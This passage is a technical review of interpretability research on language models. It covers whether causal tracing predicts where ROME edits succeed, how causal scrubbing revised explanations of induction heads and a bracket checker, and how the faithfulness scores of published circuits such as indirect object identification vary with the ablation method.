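where *p* is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means the edit raised this probability as far as it could go.

If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, facts with larger tracing effects at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, should be easier to edit there. But the correlation between tracing effect and edit success at that layer was −0.13, so facts with larger effects were slightly harder to edit. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. For many facts, tracing peaked well outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit, yet edits within that range still worked.

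They also fitted regressions to predict the rewrite score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of its variance, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. The two together explained 94.8%.

The 94.7% is less informative than it sounds. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Differences of less than four points between those layers can't explain much, so nearly all of the 94.7% must come from edits failing at the last layer. At the other layers, almost every edit succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to predict.

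The paraphrase score measures whether the new answer also appears when the prompt is reworded. It is a fairer test because the layer alone explained only 27.9% of its variance, which left plenty for tracing to explain. Adding tracing raised the figure only to 30.3%. The conclusion that tracing did not predict where to edit a fact still holds, although the contrast is smaller than the original numbers indicated.

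Hase and colleagues found that tracing added little even for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, raising the explained variance in editing success from 92.7% to 92.9%. They tested these facts separately because facts might be spread so widely that every layer stores part of them, which would make any layer a reasonable place to edit. They also found little or no link between where a fact was located and where editing worked in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, or when they located facts by setting activations to zero.

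### How averaging hid the problem

Meng and colleagues had compared the average tracing effect at each layer with the average success of editing there. Two averages can peak at the same layer even if tracing is useless for every single fact. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing effect, Space Needle | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Tracing effect, Colosseum | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
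| Average tracing effect | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Edit success, either fact | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Tracing points to the wrong layer for both facts, but it seems right on average because both averages peak at layer 6. Someone who traced only the Space Needle fact would edit layer 3, and someone who traced only the Colosseum fact would edit layer 9. Both would do worse than someone who always edited layer 6 without tracing.

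### Four altered editing tasks

Inserting a false answer may be the wrong task for this comparison. Knowing where a fact is stored might be more useful for deleting it, for example. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four other tasks, some closer to what tracing does. They also added three editing methods: MEMIT, which spreads its change over several layers, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five, with a limit on how far each weight could move.

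The table uses the paper's example prompt, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The last column shows how much of the variance in the rewrite score, in percentage points, tracing explained beyond what the choice of layer explained. Each figure is for whichever of the four methods had the largest gain.

| Task | Aim of the edit | Largest gain from tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original task) | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 0.2 |
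| Tracing Reversal | Make it give the answer it gave when the subject was noisy | 1.5 |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" likely even though the subject is noisy | 3.2 |

Only Fact Forcing showed a noticeable link between tracing results and edit success, apparently because its prompt contains noise. Fact Amplification also raises the probability of the same target, but it uses a clean prompt, and tracing added little there. In Fact Forcing, the edit has to recover the right answer from a noisy prompt, as restoring an activation does in tracing.

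Even this link is weak. It appeared mainly with fine-tuning, while tracing added only 0.3 points of explained variance for ROME and 0.9 for MEMIT. In the best case, the layer alone explained 63.4% of the variance, so it was better to ignore tracing and always edit an early-to-middle layer. The task also has little practical use, since it requires a model to recognize Madrid's university from noise.

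### Two different questions

Hase and colleagues concluded that tracing which activations carry a fact while the model is working is a different problem from finding where a change to the weights will alter the answer. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, although only some do, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. This is plausible because the blocks' outputs add up, so a strong enough "Paris" from one layer might outweigh "Seattle" from several others. But they also found the idea surprising, since rearranging a transformer's layers usually does serious damage.

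The experiment overturns the claim that tracing a fact shows which layer to edit, at least for these models and short factual prompts. The middle MLP blocks may still help to recall facts. The paper sometimes overstates its result by saying that edits succeed in layers where the fact "is not actually stored". Tracing restores activations, not weights, so a small tracing effect at a layer doesn't prove that the layer's weights play no part in storing the fact.

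Some practical advice from causal tracing also still holds. On average, ROME works best when it edits at the last token of the subject, as tracing had suggested, and experiments show that editing MLP blocks works better than editing attention. Hase and colleagues accept both points but note that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence for the choice of token.

### Swapping the subject instead of adding noise

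The tracing result itself depends on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of similar prompts. They compared adding noise to a subject such as "The Eiffel Tower" with replacing it with another, such as "The Colosseum". The effect of restoring MLP blocks had a clear peak near layer 16 when they added noise, but that peak hardly stood out when they swapped the subject. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored at once.

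Swapping subjects, like resampling ablation, removes only what differs between the two subjects, so it reveals only the components that distinguish Paris from Rome. Noise removes nearly everything about the subject, which may be closer to what "recalling a fact" means. But noise also produces inputs unlike any in the model's training data, and Zhang and Nanda suspect that this disrupts the model's normal workings. In a different task, GPT-2 small has to identify which of two people received something, and certain attention heads normally focus on the right name. Noise makes them split their attention almost evenly between the two names.

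Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the method is also highly sensitive to the amount of noise. Meng and colleagues found that much weaker noise barely changed the answers, so there was little to restore.

Restoring several layers at once also produced a clearer peak than restoring single layers, which gave only a weak one. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring a block of layers together with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. With noise, the joint effect's peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum's for blocks of 3, 5 and 10 layers. Layers may do something together that none does alone, so a large effect from restoring ten layers is evidence about those ten as a group, not about the middle one.

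Even the importance of the last subject token depends on the measure. Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect at that token by the total effect at the subject's middle tokens. With noise, the ratio was 1.74 when they measured the probability of the right answer. When they measured the *logit difference*, the model's raw score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one, the ratio was 0.77, so the middle tokens mattered more. With swapping, the ratios were 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference.

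Zhang and Nanda's findings narrow the localization claim. The middle MLP blocks stand out clearly under corruption by noise but much less under swapping, which is at least as reasonable a method. Zhang and Nanda don't call the results from noise illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks swapping produced the sharper peaks.

### Successful edits as evidence of location

Researchers often argue in the opposite direction, from editing to location. If editing a component changes a behaviour as expected, they conclude that the component is responsible for that behaviour. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested this reasoning on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads.

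The experiment used an existing method that trains a probe on every head to distinguish true answers from false ones, selects the 16 heads with the best probes, and shifts their outputs in the direction associated with true answers. The shift made the model's answers more truthful. As a control, similar shifts were applied at 16 random heads, where they did much less and often had no noticeable effect. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that the selected heads matter for truthfulness.

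But the method computes the shift from the same activations as the probe, so a head with a poor probe also gets a poor shift, which makes the control weaker than it looks. Wang and Veitch replaced the shift with the best edit they could find by training. Edits at the selected heads were then about as effective as fine-tuning across all the heads, but edits at random sets of 16 heads were often just as good. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched full fine-tuning, and none of those five had high probe accuracy.

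Each edit changes the model only through the chosen head, but it isn't fully local because its strength can depend on the outputs of every head in the same layer. This gives a single head more influence than it would have by itself, but the comparison is still fair because the selected and random heads had the same advantage. The selected heads kept a slight lead on multiple-choice questions, so they may still be special in some way that doesn't affect what the model writes.

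A successful edit therefore shows that a component *can* control a behaviour, but not that the model normally uses it for that purpose. The edit may even work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Meng and colleagues had better evidence than a single successful edit because they compared layers and tokens, but they did not make a comparison for each fact.

### Where localization has helped since

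*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) suggests that the best layer to edit depends more on the model than on the fact. The study used an improved version of ROME to edit facts at every layer of three models. One fixed layer per model and dataset usually did nearly as well as the best layer for each fact. For GPT-2 XL on one common dataset, the fixed layer had a success rate of 99.9%, compared with 100% for the best layer for each fact.

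An exception was Gemma3-12B on biographical texts, where the fixed layer reached 85.4% and the best layer for each fact reached 93.0%. The layer chosen by causal tracing reached only 68.2%. In an additional comparison, tracing did better than choosing layers at random, so averaged tracing results seem to contain some information about where to edit. A faster method based on gradients beat tracing in almost every comparison on GPT-2 XL, but its overall score averaged only about 2% higher.

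The best layer varies more when an edit has to carry over to another language. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) edited 82 facts in English in Llama-3.1-8B and measured how poorly each edit fitted other languages. For Hindi, the best layer ranged from 4 to 24 depending on the fact, and the most common best layer was best for only 27 of the 82.

Other results support the idea that where tracing locates a fact and where editing can change it are separate questions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, Dream, tracing agreed strongly with other ways of locating facts, but its correlation with editing success across layers was only 0.33. Edits worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing had identified.

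Some researchers have found tracing useful. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, editing layers chosen by tracing worked better than editing the last three layers on four of five measures. Three of the gains were less than half a point, and the fourth raised a generalization score from 70.9 to 75.0. The last layers are a weak baseline, though, given how badly ROME did at GPT-J's last layer. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) combines tracing with tests that transplant weights, because finding the activations that matter may not be enough to identify which weights to change. It reports that the layers chosen this way are important for making a model forget particular people without forgetting others.

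All of these studies are limited because nobody knows where the facts really are. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, dealt with this by planting facts in known weights. They continued training two language models on the personal details of invented people, who were divided into groups, and let training on each group's details change only that group's own random 5% of the weights. They then used existing methods to try to remove some of the details, and measured how well the changes matched the right weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

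For email addresses in the smaller model, the most precise existing method scored 0.515, even though the model's answers suggested that the addresses had been removed. A simple method that was given the location of the right weights scored 0.915. To check whether the addresses were really gone, Boglioni and colleagues briefly retrained the models on other people's details and questioned them again. Models edited with the simple method leaked the fewest addresses. For phone numbers and driver's licences, however, the best existing method resisted this attack equally well.

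So accurate localization can help, at least when a fact has a definite location, which the experiment guarantees but ordinary training may not. The experiment also scattered the planted weights at random through almost the whole network, so a method that picks out whole layers, as causal tracing does, could not have found them. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that developers who train on sensitive data could confine it to chosen weights from the start, so they would not have to search for it later.

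## Induction heads and a bracket checker: explanations revised by causal scrubbing

Causal tracing only shows where in a model something happens. A full explanation of a behaviour also has to cover what each part computes and how the parts fit together. In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published *causal scrubbing*, a method for testing all of these claims at once, and tried it on explanations of two small transformers. The first contained *induction heads*, attention heads that help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. The second decided whether a string of brackets was balanced. Both explanations were incomplete, and Redwood revised them.

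### Swapping activations that should be interchangeable

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduces the method with a tiny model that takes three numbers as input. Components A, B and C feed into an output, D. The hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, and D is "yes" if either check succeeds, while C and the third number have no effect on D.

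If this is right, A's activation should carry the same information for every input that starts with a number above 3. For the input (5, 6, 7), all of these swaps should be harmless:

| Activation | Replacement can come from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Any input whose first number is above 3 | (8, 0, 4) |
| B | Any input whose second number is above 3 | (1, 9, 2) |
| C | Any input | (2, 1, 5) |

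Causal scrubbing makes all these swaps at once, choosing the replacements at random, and repeats this for many inputs. In a longer calculation, it works backwards from the output and makes swaps at every stage. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before.

Suppose a researcher wrongly believed that A's threshold was 6. They would then treat inputs starting with 5 and 1 as interchangeable for A. On the input (5, 2, 7), the model correctly answers "yes" because 5 is above 3. If A's activation is replaced with the one from (1, 0, 4), the model answers "no", and the drop in performance reveals the mistake.

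Redwood measured performance by the model's loss, an error score that is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability. *Loss recovered* places the loss after the swaps on a scale between two reference points:

loss recovered = (*L*_baseline − *L*_scrubbed) / (*L*_baseline − *L*_original).

*L*_original is the loss of the untouched model, and *L*_baseline is the loss when the swaps destroy all the relevant information. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* warns that the result is not a true fraction, since it can be negative or exceed 100%. The two case studies also used different baselines, so their percentages can't be compared.

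A vague hypothesis can easily get a high score. For example, claiming only that the whole model matters permits no harmful swaps, so the score is 100%. The score is therefore informative only when considered alongside how specific the hypothesis is.

### The standard account of induction heads

An attention head compares a *query* from the current token with a *key* from each token so far, and then copies in the *values* of the tokens that match best. (These keys and values are not the ones that ROME edits.) Suppose a text mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs". The model splits the name into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", so it should now predict "ley". On the standard account, it does this in two steps:

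1. A head in the first layer, the *previous-token head*, marks the first "ley" with the information that "urs" came just before it.
2. At the second "urs", an induction head in the second layer looks for a token marked in this way, finds "ley" and copies it as the prediction.

The induction head's query and value should therefore depend only on the tokens themselves, and its key only on what the previous-token head copied from one token back. Redwood tested these three claims in *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, using a model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP blocks. The researchers paired each text with a second text chosen at random, which supplied everything that should not matter. They scored only predictions that followed certain tokens, chosen because repetition often helps predict what comes after them.

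The untouched model had a loss of 0.160. When both induction heads received all their input from the second text, the loss rose to 0.213. Swapping according to the standard account recovered only 35% of that difference, for a loss of about 0.194. Redwood then revised the account four times (all figures are percentages of loss recovered):

| Hypothesis | Query only | Key only | Value only | All three |
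|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| All first-layer heads contribute, but only through their typical attention to the current or previous token | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Queries and keys draw on the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Four first-layer heads also run without any swaps | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| For queries, three of those heads act as if they looked only at the current token; keys as in the third row | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |

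In each row, the joint score is close to the product of the three separate scores. For the standard account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is about 0.36. One would expect this if the head needs all three inputs to be right and the errors are roughly independent. Testing only the values would have given the account a score of 0.90.

The third row allows for a head that responds more strongly when two tokens in a row match, as "D" and "urs" do in the example. The score then rose to 91% when Redwood left four heads alone, but this explained little about what those heads do. Three of them attend to earlier copies of the current token. Copies of a token have the same initial vector, so attending to them should give the same result as attending to the current token. Adding this assumption to the hypothesis lowered the score to 86% but made the explanation more specific.

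A further revision reached 89% by allowing for cases where the previous-token head attends to a token other than the previous one. In "I've", for example, the model splits the apostrophe into two tokens, and the head at "ve" attends to "I" instead of either of them.

Induction heads in this model do match and copy, but they use more of the context than the standard two-step account allows. This may not have surprised the researchers who proposed that account, since Redwood asked some of them to guess how much loss the simple version would recover, and their guesses were roughly right. The experiment covers one very small model, and the recovered share was lower when Redwood scored predictions after every token. The next section covers a later statistical test of the induction circuit.

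### How a small transformer checks brackets

The second model had three layers with two attention heads each, and classified strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if it has as many "(" as ")" and, reading from the right, never has more "(" than ")". The string "())(" meets the first condition but not the second, because it ends in "(".

Redwood had already worked out an explanation by studying the model's attention patterns and outputs. A first-layer head calculates what share of the brackets from each position to the end are "(". Two later heads use this to compare the overall counts, and a third checks the running count at every position. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, describe what happened when they tested increasingly detailed versions:

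| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched model) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| 1. Two heads compare the counts and one checks the running count | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| 2. The two heads also check that the string starts with "(" | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| 3. As 2, plus how the two heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| 4. As 2, plus how the third head gets its information | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
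| 5. All of the above | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Baseline (answers shuffled among the strings) | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The high-level claims held up fairly well, recovering 88% to 93% of the loss. The most detailed version recovered 72%, so the explanation was missing something about how the heads get their information.

Version 4 at first recovered only 77%. It treats the information at each position as a separate pass or fail, so the swaps for one string can come from up to 40 other strings. A false failure signal at a single position is enough to make the model answer "unbalanced". The score rose to 84% when Chan and colleagues accounted for the first-layer head also paying some attention to brackets before its own position. Causal scrubbing thus led them to a more accurate description of that head.

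Causal scrubbing was much worse at flagging the mistake in version 1. Strings that start with ")" are never balanced, and the two heads detect them. Version 1 left this out but still recovered 88%, which does not by itself suggest an error. The team knew to look for one because they had already plotted the heads' outputs.

### Worse than a constant guess

About 26% of the strings were balanced. A program that ignored the brackets and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of 0.573, less than half that of the most detailed explanation. On the scale above, that loss would count as 87% recovered. By this standard, versions 1 and 3 barely beat this constant guess, and only version 2 clearly does.

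The scale is so generous because its zero point is a very high loss. The unmodified model is almost certain of every answer, so shuffling its answers produces many confident mistakes, which raise the loss sharply. Redwood chose this baseline because it wanted to explain why the model makes its guesses, including how confident it is in them.

The version that recovered 72% of the loss still contains information about the model. After the swaps, the model classified 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". Its loss was high because it remained very confident when it was wrong, and lowering its confidence would probably bring the loss below that of a constant guess. But these figures don't support reading "72% of the loss recovered" as nearly three-quarters of an explanation.

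### False explanations that pass

Causal scrubbing can also accept a false hypothesis, because it compares average losses and errors can cancel out. Suppose a model is meant to add four numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. To test the false claim that the model ignores the last number, causal scrubbing replaces that number at random. Half the time the number stays the same, and the error is still 2. A quarter of the time 1 becomes −1, which lowers the answer by 2 and makes it correct. In the other quarter −1 becomes 1, and the error grows to 4. The average error is still 2, so the false claim recovers 100% of the loss.

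This kind of cancellation can happen only when a model makes mistakes, because swaps can't improve on perfect answers. It is therefore a bigger concern for language models, which often predict the next word badly, than for the bracket checker. Comparing the losses example by example would expose it. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) retests the first induction hypothesis on a scale where 100% requires the same loss on every example. Redwood preferred averages because a model's individual outputs contain noise, which a hypothesis would also have to explain under a stricter measure.

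A related problem arose in the bracket experiments. The input to the third head is a sum of several terms. When the team made the 77% version more specific by drawing these terms from different strings, the score rose to 84%, although a more specific hypothesis should score lower. Mixing the strings had diluted the false signals of failure. The hypothesis also permits drawing all the terms from one string, which brings the score back down to 77%, so the team rejected the improvement. They suggested letting an adversary choose the permitted swaps that lower the score most.

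Even then, the method would test only part of an explanation. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that causal scrubbing uses the hypothesis only to choose which inputs to swap. In the three-number example, it checks whether A's activations for 5 and 8 are interchangeable, but it never replaces a "yes" from A with a "no" to see whether D responds as predicted.

### Limited use and rising cost

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, later commented on Redwood Research's post that there had been little follow-up. Shlegeris attributed this to the work needed to implement the method, a lack of interest in checking explanations, and causal scrubbing making explanations look bad, which Shlegeris believed they were. The results helped persuade Redwood to stop doing interpretability research a few months later. Shlegeris had also become less sure how to interpret the scores, writing "I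 don't really know what those numbers mean". Shlegeris proposed judging explanations by whether they help with a practical task, such as finding inputs that fool the model.

Another commenter replied that researchers had used causal scrubbing on several toy models, and that an explanation of how one network does modular arithmetic had held up quite well. Barez and colleagues have since described the method as one of two popular approaches to validating circuits. *The Key Handoff* (2026) uses a version of it, alongside other interventions, to study how three hybrid language models look up information in a prompt. Swaps that kept the lookup key the same preserved the models' behaviour, but swaps that kept only the answer or its row did not.

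The full method is hard to use on larger explanations because it requires so much computation. Causal scrubbing treats every path from the input to the output as a separate calculation, so each can receive its own swaps. If an explanation has ten stages with two parts each, and every part uses both parts of the stage before, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths. With twenty stages there are over a million. The most detailed bracket hypothesis already needed up to 51 different inputs to test a single string, in a model with only six attention heads. The check therefore requires the most computation for long, densely connected explanations, which also contain the most claims that could be wrong.

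## Published language-model circuits tested again

Causal scrubbing is resource-intensive, so researchers who propose a circuit in a language model usually run a simpler check. They ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how well the model still does the task, which gives the circuit's *faithfulness score*. Later work on several well-known circuits found that the score depends heavily on the ablation method, that some circuits contain unnecessary connections, and that very different circuits can perform equally well.

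### The indirect object identification circuit

The best-known example concerns sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, and GPT-2 small gets this right 99.3% of the time. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, proposed that the model finds the names, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the other. They attributed this to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, and most of the work happens in three steps:

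1. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* detect that the name has appeared before.
2. *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. *Name mover heads* attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The circuit has four other types of head. Previous-token heads and induction heads also help detect the repetition, and negative name movers make the right answer less likely. The fourth type, *backup name movers*, was a surprise. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell by only 5%, because the backups took over.

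"Interpretability in the Wild: a Circuit for Indirect Object Identification in GPT-2 small" tested its whole circuit by mean-ablating every attention head outside it. The averages came from sentences with the same grammar but three different names, so the replacement values held no clue about which name was repeated. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, which gives the reported faithfulness of 87%. The test left all the MLP blocks intact, and the model can't do the task without them, so the circuit's 26 heads are not a complete mechanism.

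Wang and colleagues knew that this score was not enough, because a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model, within 0.1. So they also removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model to see whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the researchers removed random sets of heads or all heads of one type. But a search for the worst set found one that left a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the model's original logit difference, so the circuit evidently leaves out something the model can use.

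One of Wang and colleagues' tests needed no ablation. If the model relies on detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle made the model rate the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time. Adding another mention of John instead left the error rate at 0.4%. This supports the proposed account of how the model chooses a name, although the researchers concede that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit.

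### One circuit, many scores

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven circuit studies and found that no two were the same. They then rescored the indirect object circuit, changing one choice at a time:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Resampling ablation instead of mean ablation | Lower |
| Ablating connections between components instead of whole heads | Higher, with a median well above 100% when limited to the circuit's token positions |
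| Ignoring the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Computing the mean from more sentences | Higher |
| Using only sentences that mention the repeated name first | Higher |
| Computing a percentage for each sentence before averaging | Higher |

The drop from resampling was statistically significant when they ablated heads, but not when they ablated connections.

A score above 100% means that the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does. This can happen when ablation removes parts of the model that work against the right answer. The circuit is supposed to match the model, so a score above 100% is not better than 100%. It is also a problem for the original claim, because that claim specified connections as well as heads, and ablating connections at the specified positions tests it most closely.

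The order of averaging matters because the percentage divides by the full model's logit difference, which can be tiny. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.05 for the model and 2 for the circuit, a score of 98%. Scoring each sentence first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. Some real sentences scored tens of thousands of percent.

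Even the middle half of the scores, which excludes these outliers, covered a range of up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. The 87% claim therefore applies only to the average, under one kind of ablation.

Two other circuits had similar problems. One recalls whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. Under resampling ablation its accuracy was 0%, compared with 33% for guessing. The replacement activations came from an athlete in a different sport, so they supplied a wrong answer. The researchers who proposed this circuit were only trying to find where the model recalls the sport, so the score doesn't refute their findings.

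### A connection that belongs to the circuit under only one ablation

Nobody knows the correct circuit in GPT-2, so Miller and colleagues also used tiny transformers whose weights come from a compiler called Tracr rather than from training. One of them, X-Proportion, takes a string of letters and outputs, at each letter, the share of x's so far. For "y x z x w", it should output 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

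An MLP block marks each x, and an attention head averages the marks up to the current position. The head also needs each letter's position in the string, which it gets from a direct connection to the input. The model uses nothing else from that connection.

Zero ablation of the connection removes the position information that the head uses to identify earlier letters, so this test includes the connection in the circuit. Resampling ablation instead replaces the connection's value with its value from another string, such as "z w w y x". The position information is the same in both strings, so the output doesn't change and this test excludes the connection.

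The smaller and larger circuits are consistent with each other. Zero ablation correctly shows that the program needs this connection, and resampling correctly shows that the connection carries nothing relevant that varies between inputs. It would be wrong, though, to conclude from the resampling result that the model doesn't use position.

In an earlier study, researchers made an error in grading three algorithms that find circuits automatically. The algorithms all used resampling or an approximation to it, but the answer key assumed zero ablation, and none of them fully recovered the "correct" circuits. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on connections and used an answer key based on resampling. All three then recovered the circuits perfectly, both for X-Proportion and for a model that reverses a sequence.

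For the indirect object task, they suggest zero ablation to find out what makes GPT-2 output a name at all, and mean ablation to find out what makes it output one name rather than the other. That advice is sensible, but some of the variation in the scores comes from choices unrelated to any question about the model, such as the number of sentences used to compute a mean.

### Removing information without inserting any

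*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes two ways that ablating a component can worsen a model's performance. *Deletion* removes information the model needed, while *spoofing* inserts misleading information, as when the activations for a basketball player replace those for a football player. Only the performance lost through deletion measures how much the component's information mattered.

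To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's activation with whichever constant does the least damage:

*a*\* = arg minₐ E[*L*(*M*(*x*, *a*), *M*(*x*))].

Here *M*(*x*) is the model's normal output for input *x*, *M*(*x*, *a*) is its output with the component fixed at *a*, *L* measures the difference between the two, and E is the average over inputs. No replacement chosen without regard to the input can do less damage on average than the best constant. Zero and the mean are two possible constants, and resampling picks a constant at random, so its average damage can't be lower than the best constant's.

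Li and Janson find the constant for optimal ablation by starting from the mean and improving it by gradient descent. They tested this on the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the indirect object task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. They argue that the extra damage from the other methods is spoofing, because the best constant carries no more information about the input than the other replacements do.

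They also compared each method's ranking of the components with that of *counterfactual ablation*, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. This avoids much of the confusion but requires designing suitable sentence pairs for every task. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

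Circuits found with optimal ablation were also smaller and had lower loss than those found with earlier methods. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, now includes optimal ablation as an option for finding circuits. However, optimal ablation doesn't remove the ambiguity in X-Proportion. The position information is the same for every string, so its best replacement is itself, and the connection would probably drop out here too.

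### Statistical tests of six circuits

A score of 87% is also hard to interpret without knowing what other circuits would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, designed three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs. The tolerance was 10 percentage points either way.
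- **Independence:** with the circuit knocked out, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** every connection in the circuit should matter. For comparison, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing a connection from one of those. A single unnecessary connection is enough to fail.

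The tests covered two compiled Tracr models, whose circuits are known, and four circuits that researchers had found in trained models. The induction circuit continues repeated sequences in a model with two layers of attention heads. The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function, in a model with four such layers. The indirect object circuit and the *greater-than* circuit are both in GPT-2 small. The *greater-than* circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

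| Circuit | Share of inputs on which it beat the full model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Always tied | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The docstring circuit passed only one test, and that result is doubtful. An appendix to the same paper reports that fewer than half of the circuit's connections mattered significantly more than the randomly added ones, and it lists only the induction and compiled circuits as minimal.

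The induction circuit did best of the four, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Shi and colleagues tested it with zero ablation, because its discoverers had used that method, and tested the other three with activations from altered prompts. The circuit also passed the independence test, but this means only that they found no significant dependence, and they didn't measure how often the test misses a real one. It failed the equivalence test, which fits Redwood's finding that the standard account of induction heads is incomplete.

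Shi and colleagues then removed connections from the circuits, starting with the least important. They could remove about 20% of the indirect object circuit and about half of the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness. This overturns any claim that these two circuits are as small as possible. The result doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, who had called a head necessary if removing it mattered after *some* other set of heads was gone. A backup head passes that test but fails the newer one, because removing it makes little difference while the main heads are working.

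### What the random baselines show

Shi and colleagues nevertheless found the four circuits "far from being random subnetworks". They built random circuits from paths between input and output, and compared their faithfulness with that of the published circuits. The indirect object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. The docstring and induction circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of their models.

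A random circuit containing 90% of a model's connections can be easy to beat because it may lack some that the task needs. If a task depends on 50 particular connections and each has an independent 90% chance of being in the random circuit, all 50 will be there only about 0.5% of the time. The result is good evidence that the published circuits contain connections that matter, but a circuit with many connections the task doesn't need could also pass.

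Knocking out any of the four circuits did more damage than knocking out an equal number of connections from the rest of the model. But knocking out the indirect object or greater-than circuit also did more damage than knocking out the entire model. That effect disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues attribute it to artifacts of the data, and spoofing may be the reason. The model answers the other prompt if all its activations come from that prompt, but if only the circuit's activations are replaced, parts of the model work on two different prompts at once. The size of the damage is therefore a poor measure of how good a circuit is.

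Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) later used random baselines on a larger scale in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, using the task of copying a word that had followed the same five words earlier in a sequence. Every circuit outperformed 100 random sets of connections of the same size. Knocking out the circuit reduced accuracy to 0% in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six. These random sets were easier to beat than those of Shi and colleagues, because they didn't have to form a path from input to output.

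### Many circuits for one task

The same 75 circuits are also evidence against treating an extracted circuit as the only one for its task. Bayat Makou and colleagues used sequences of rare words, common words and words in between, and ran the extraction three times for each kind. The circuits for rare and common words differed, but repeated extractions for the same kind of word differed almost as much, so the difference is weak evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three extractions.

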